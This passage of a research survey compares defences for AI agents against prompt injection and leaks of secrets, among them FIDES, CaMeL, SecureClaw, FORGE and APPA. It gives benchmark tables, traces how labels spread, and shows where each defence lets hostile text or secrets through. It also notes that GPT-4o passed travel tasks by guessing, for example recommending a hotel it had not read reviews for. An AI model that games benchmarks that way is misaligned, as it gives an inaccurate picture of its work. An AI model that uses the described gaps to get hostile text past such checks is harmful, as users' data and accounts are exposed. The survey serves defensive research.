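The paper's headline loss of 6.3 percentage points from hiding applies only to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. With GPT-4o, the loss was 23.7 points. With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, which means it completed about a fifth more tasks with GPT-4o and over a third more with o1.

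Costa and colleagues also sorted the tasks by hand according to whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on hidden data. Their policies should block most tasks where it does, so the share of remaining tasks is a rough upper limit on FIDES's completion rate.

| Kind of task | Upper limit for FIDES | FIDES with o1, checks on | Basic planner with o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 95% | 64.5% | 48.0% |
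| Travel | 90% | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| Banking | 56% | 56.2% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 57% | 54.3% | 17.1% |

In banking and Slack, FIDES with o1 completed almost as many tasks as the policy allowed, so a better model would hardly help unless someone relaxed the policy. In office work, the policy ruled out few tasks, but FIDES still fell 30 points short of the limit. Part of that shortfall is due to o1, since the basic planner completed only 70% of the office tasks even with the checks off. In travel, the basic planner did better than FIDES because the policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so hiding the text made the work harder without any benefit.

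Some failures were plain mistakes. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the planner needlessly fetched the list of all channels, which made its context untrusted. In other tasks, it mixed up its variable names.

Benchmarks that check only the final result can also reward a model for guessing. Costa and colleagues tested a stricter planner that could pass hidden text along but never read it or ask a second model about it. None of the travel tasks should be possible under that restriction, but GPT-4o completed 43% of them, partly by guessing. For example, it recommended a hotel without seeing its reviews. o1 completed 2%, probably because it followed its instruction to stop when it needed to read something.

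These experiments blocked forbidden calls instead of asking a user to approve them, but the first table gives a rough idea of how many approvals each planner would have needed. With o1, turning on the checks lowered the basic planner's score by about 40 points and FIDES's by about 17. If an approval would have rescued each lost task, the planners would have needed a user's help in about 40% and 17% of tasks, respectively. The true numbers could differ, since one task may need several approvals and an agent sometimes finds another way to complete the task after a refusal.

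### CaMeL and SecureClaw on the same tasks

Ma and Schmid (2026) tested CaMeL against their own design, SecureClaw. A trusted gateway stores protected data and gives the model a reference ID with a short summary, such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday" for an invoice. When the model proposes an action, a policy engine approves that exact request. A separate program then confirms that nothing has changed since the approval, inserts the real data and carries out the action.

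All the systems in the table used GPT-4o-mini. Progent is a system of programmable limits on tool calls.

| System | Successful attacks, of 629 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 198 | 68 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |

CaMeL completed half as many tasks as SecureClaw, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference in security is much less certain. If the two systems were equally secure and four attacks succeeded in total, all four would succeed against the same system by chance one time in eight.

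The comparison probably understates what CaMeL can do. Ma and Schmid connected it to the benchmark through an adapter, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model. CaMeL's planner must write a complete, correct program before seeing any data, which is likely harder for a weak model than choosing one step at a time.

The scoring also helped SecureClaw somewhat. Its software replaced reference IDs with the real values in tool calls, and in the agent's answers before the benchmark compared them with the expected text. In a separate set of runs, switching this off reduced completed tasks from 55 to 45, still well above 29. The design is supposed to insert real values into tool calls, so it is fair to count some of those ten tasks.

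SecureClaw's planner receives more information than CaMeL's. It gets summaries made by fixed rules, which replace email addresses, account numbers and links with tokens but keep up to 512 characters of each text field. A stranger's sentences can therefore reach the planner, and so can a secret written in ordinary prose. Ma and Schmid made 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one secret, and the summaries revealed a difference in 35 of them. These included all 12 pairs in which the secret was in the part of a message body that the summary kept.

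A small test by Ma and Schmid bears on whether restricting actions is enough. They used 24 attacked scenarios from AgentLeak, a benchmark of leaks in multi-agent systems. With checks on actions but no reference IDs, secrets leaked through messages between agents in five scenarios. With reference IDs, none leaked that way, even without the checks on actions.

Hiding too many fields only slightly reduced task performance in this design. It still completed about 82% of AgentLeak tasks when the software wrongly protected up to 20% of the harmless fields. Failing to protect sensitive fields was more serious, since randomly missing 1% of them exposed protected values in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios. Because the model can still pass a hidden value to a tool, a developer who is unsure about a field can usually hide it without losing much performance.

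### Checking each argument

FIDES's policies often block an action because of something elsewhere in the context. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tried checking where each part of the action came from instead. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that could have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks this record against a set of rules. The main rules of their "provenance policy" are:

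- If untrusted text could have influenced a message, its recipient must come from the user's request or another trusted source.
- The user must have asked for this kind of effect, such as a deletion or a password change.
- The target, such as the file to delete, must be one that the user named or that follows from the user's description.

The last rule is hard to enforce. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the agent has to get the file's name from a listing that may also contain an attacker's files. FORGE therefore identifies the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent chose the same one. But after the first deletion, a new listing would show the next file as the largest, and the agent could delete that one too. Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that blocks the deletion if any listing in the record shows a different file as the largest.

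They compared this policy with their own version of FIDES's policy on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. In all four rows of the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. The tool filter has a model read the user's request and choose the necessary tools before the agent starts work.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
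|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.2% |

The last column excludes attacks in which the software blocked the tool calls. The provenance policy nearly doubled the completion rate without measurably reducing security in this test.

A hostile email could still change the wording of a message to an approved recipient, because the policy's rules check the recipient and not the text. The policy also relies on software to decide from the user's wording whether they asked for an action such as a cancellation. Rules as specific as the one about the largest file were probably written with AgentDojo's tasks in mind, so a firm would have to write others for its own work and might not get 62.5%.

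Palumbo and colleagues got the 33.2% by applying the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which has no text hidden from it, rather than by testing FIDES as its designers built it. The nearest equivalent in Costa and colleagues' results is the basic planner with checks on, at 41.9%. FIDES itself reached 50.0% with the same model. Costa and colleagues didn't repeat the user's request, and without that repetition the provenance policy completed 57.3% of tasks. This fairer comparison reduces the provenance policy's lead from 29 points to about 7, and differences in labels and prompts could account for some of the remaining gap. A developer could also hide text and check each argument in the same system.

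### Which comparisons are fair?

The fairest experiments change one thing at a time. Costa and colleagues kept the model, tasks and policies fixed and changed only whether the planner could read untrusted text. Palumbo and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed the policy. Ma and Schmid compared CaMeL with SecureClaw on the same model and tasks, but the two systems differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the result which part of CaMeL caused its losses.

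Completion rates from different papers are hard to compare directly because the undefended agents also have different completion rates. It makes more sense to compare each design's rate with that of the same model undefended.

| Design and model | Undefended | Defended | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 60.8% | 9 |
| FORGE with the provenance policy, GPT-4o | 83.7% | 62.5% | 21 |
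| FIDES, o1 | 84.0% | 60.8% | 23 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 50.0% | 34 |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 29.9% | 40 |

The designs offer different protection, so these results still don't rank them. SecureClaw's performance loss is small partly because its planner reads summaries of untrusted text. CaMeL's result may depend as much on its policy checks as on its planning, since turning off the checks nearly doubled its completion rate in Garby and colleagues' banking rerun. All these tests used fixed attacks, so they can't show which design would best resist an attacker who adapts.

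### Label creep in a long task

Most AgentDojo tasks are short, and label creep gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls and reads a secret at call 5. Everything it writes from then on could contain the secret, so 16 of the 20 calls (5 to 20) carry the secret label. In general, if an agent reads a secret at call *k* of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 calls carry the label.

Once the first secret has labeled the context, reading more secrets has no further effect. If *b* of *n* calls read secrets at random points, the first of them comes on average at call (*n* + 1)/(*b* + 1). With four such calls out of 20, that is call 4.2, so about 17 calls carry the label.

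Now suppose the main agent gives the secret part of the job to a helper with its own context, and the helper makes 4 of the 20 calls. Only those 4 carry the label. But the helper usually has to report back, and if the main agent reads a report based on the secret, its own context takes on the label. If the helper made calls 5 to 8, the main agent's remaining 12 calls are then labeled too, and the total is 16 again. The helper therefore reduces the number of labeled calls only if the main agent never reads the report, or if someone decides the report is safe to release.

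Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread when several agents share a task. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls, divided each among five or more agents, and counted the calls that carried a sensitive label. Once an agent received sensitive information, it kept the label for the rest of the task.

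The best arrangement let every agent message every other directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of marked calls by about 5 percentage points over direct messaging. A hierarchy of managers raised it by about 4 points, and a ring by about 3. A coordinator reads whatever it passes on, so it picks up the secret's label and spreads it to agents that didn't need the secret.

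Giving the sensitive calls to the same few agents reduced the spread in every arrangement. Using more agents also helped, but it creates more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all message one another have 10 connections, and 20 agents have 190.

These simulations didn't use a language model. They count labelled calls, and a labelled call hurts task performance only if a policy blocks it. The simulated agents also couldn't hide values in variables or release information, so the results overstate the problem for a system like FIDES. Splitting a job among 20 real agents would probably cause additional mistakes, which the simulations leave out. Gregory and colleagues' main conclusion still seems sound, because labels kept spreading even when each agent communicated only with those whose results it needed. A good arrangement of agents can slow label creep, but the system still needs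 some way to release information.

### Disposable branches

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, let an ordinary agent create a helper when it needs one. Their example is a support agent that has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. Reading the report directly would mark the agent's context as suspicious and block the update. With APPA, the agent does this instead:

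1. It starts a branch, which is a copy of the conversation so far with the same label.
2. Before the branch reads anything, the agent fixes the form of the answer. Here it is a ticket number, a severity and a component, with the last two chosen from fixed lists.
3. The branch reads the report, and only the branch's label changes.
4. The software checks that the answer has the right form, returns it to the main agent and discards the branch's conversation.

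The form can't include free text, so the answer is much like FIDES's yes-or-no answers, but the branch is a temporary copy of the agent instead of a permanent second model.

The most informative test used Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office scenarios designed to cause label creep. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88.0% of 200 runs with branches and 56.5% without them. No attack succeeded in either case.

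Kravchenko and colleagues also report that two FIDES set-ups completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. These results are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the researchers chose the set-ups' policies, which omitted several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. On AgentThreatBench, an outside benchmark, the gap between APPA and the FIDES set-ups was smaller and sometimes favored FIDES. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts, for example, APPA completed 64.2% of runs and one FIDES set-up completed 72.5%.

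They left out AgentDojo because current models resist its attacks without any defence, and because its tasks usually end soon after the agent reads the untrusted text. With so little work left after that point, the AgentDojo figures above can't reflect much of the performance lost to label creep.

Branches protect only the main agent's context. Discarding a branch doesn't undo an email it has already sent. As with FIDES's short answers, the value a branch returns can still reveal something about a secret or be false, for example by reporting a critical fault as minor. The developer has to decide whether to treat the returned answer as trusted or public, because APPA's checks on its form can't determine that.

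### Approvals and deliberate exceptions

When a policy blocks something the user wants, somebody has to make an exception. A narrow exception is safer, but an agent that gets only narrow ones has to ask more often.

Each APPA approval covers a single tool call with exact arguments. It doesn't change the label on the context, so the next call that breaks the policy needs a new approval. A person, a fixed rule or a second model can give approval, within limits that the developer sets in advance.

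Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on FIDES in 2026 to reduce the need for approvals through better planning. As Kravchenko and colleagues describe it, PRUDENTIA shows the planner the labels and policies, and the planner tries to make progress without breaking the policies. When it gets stuck, it can either ask a person to approve the action or endorse the untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. Costa and colleagues had suggested such a planner, which might have avoided the needless request for the list of Slack channels.

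Good planning like this needn't weaken security, because the same checks still run before each action. An endorsement is riskier because it covers every later action that uses the data, so endorsing a hostile email by mistake could do more damage than wrongly approving one message.

Declassification makes similar exceptions for secrets. SecureClaw's summaries are one form of it. They let the planner do useful work with documents it can't open, but they weaken security by exposing whatever information they contain. Exceptions can also go into the agent's program in advance, as in Randori, where they helped one model complete more banking tasks but let two attacks through.

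### Time and tokens

The policy checks themselves are fast. FORGE's took less than a millisecond in a test with customer-service agents. SecureClaw's took about 15 milliseconds, or 149 when it split the check between two servers for privacy. Ma and Schmid compare this with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds a model takes to reply.

The extra time comes mainly from additional model calls. In FIDES, each question to the quarantined model adds a turn. Costa and colleagues hadn't optimised this and suggest sending questions in batches. Isolating the planner adds more overhead for an agent that operates a screen, where it nearly doubled the number of tokens.

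Refusals also take time, because the agent often tries again. In the AgentDojo tests by Palumbo and colleagues, the average run took 5.9 seconds with the repeated request alone, 7.7 with the provenance policy and 10.2 with FIDES's policy. The provenance policy raised the average by 30% but the median by only about 6%, so most runs were apparently almost as fast as without it, while a minority took much longer.

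### What the agent learns from a refusal

Agents complete more tasks when a refusal comes with possible next steps. In APPA, the software lists steps that could clear a block, such as finishing an earlier step, getting an approval or using a branch. Removing these lists reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on Bench-Corp from 88.0% to 35.0%, a bigger drop than from removing branches. Without such a list, an agent may respond to a block by gathering more information. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this can't help when the context's label caused the block, because reading can only make the label stricter.

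After a refusal, SecureClaw sends a hint from a fixed template, such as a suggestion to save a draft and ask for approval. Because the templates are fixed, the hints reveal none of the protected data. In 50 attacked tasks from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the hints raised the completion rate from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without them.

Enforcing the right policy can even increase the number of tasks an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues turned the written rules of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into FORGE policies. The three models they tested already had the rules in their prompts but sometimes broke them, for example by adding bags that the customer hadn't asked for. When FORGE blocked calls that broke the rules and explained why, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini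 3.1 Pro's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. These policies blocked mistakes that would often have made the task fail anyway, whereas a policy against prompt injection often blocks actions that the user wants.
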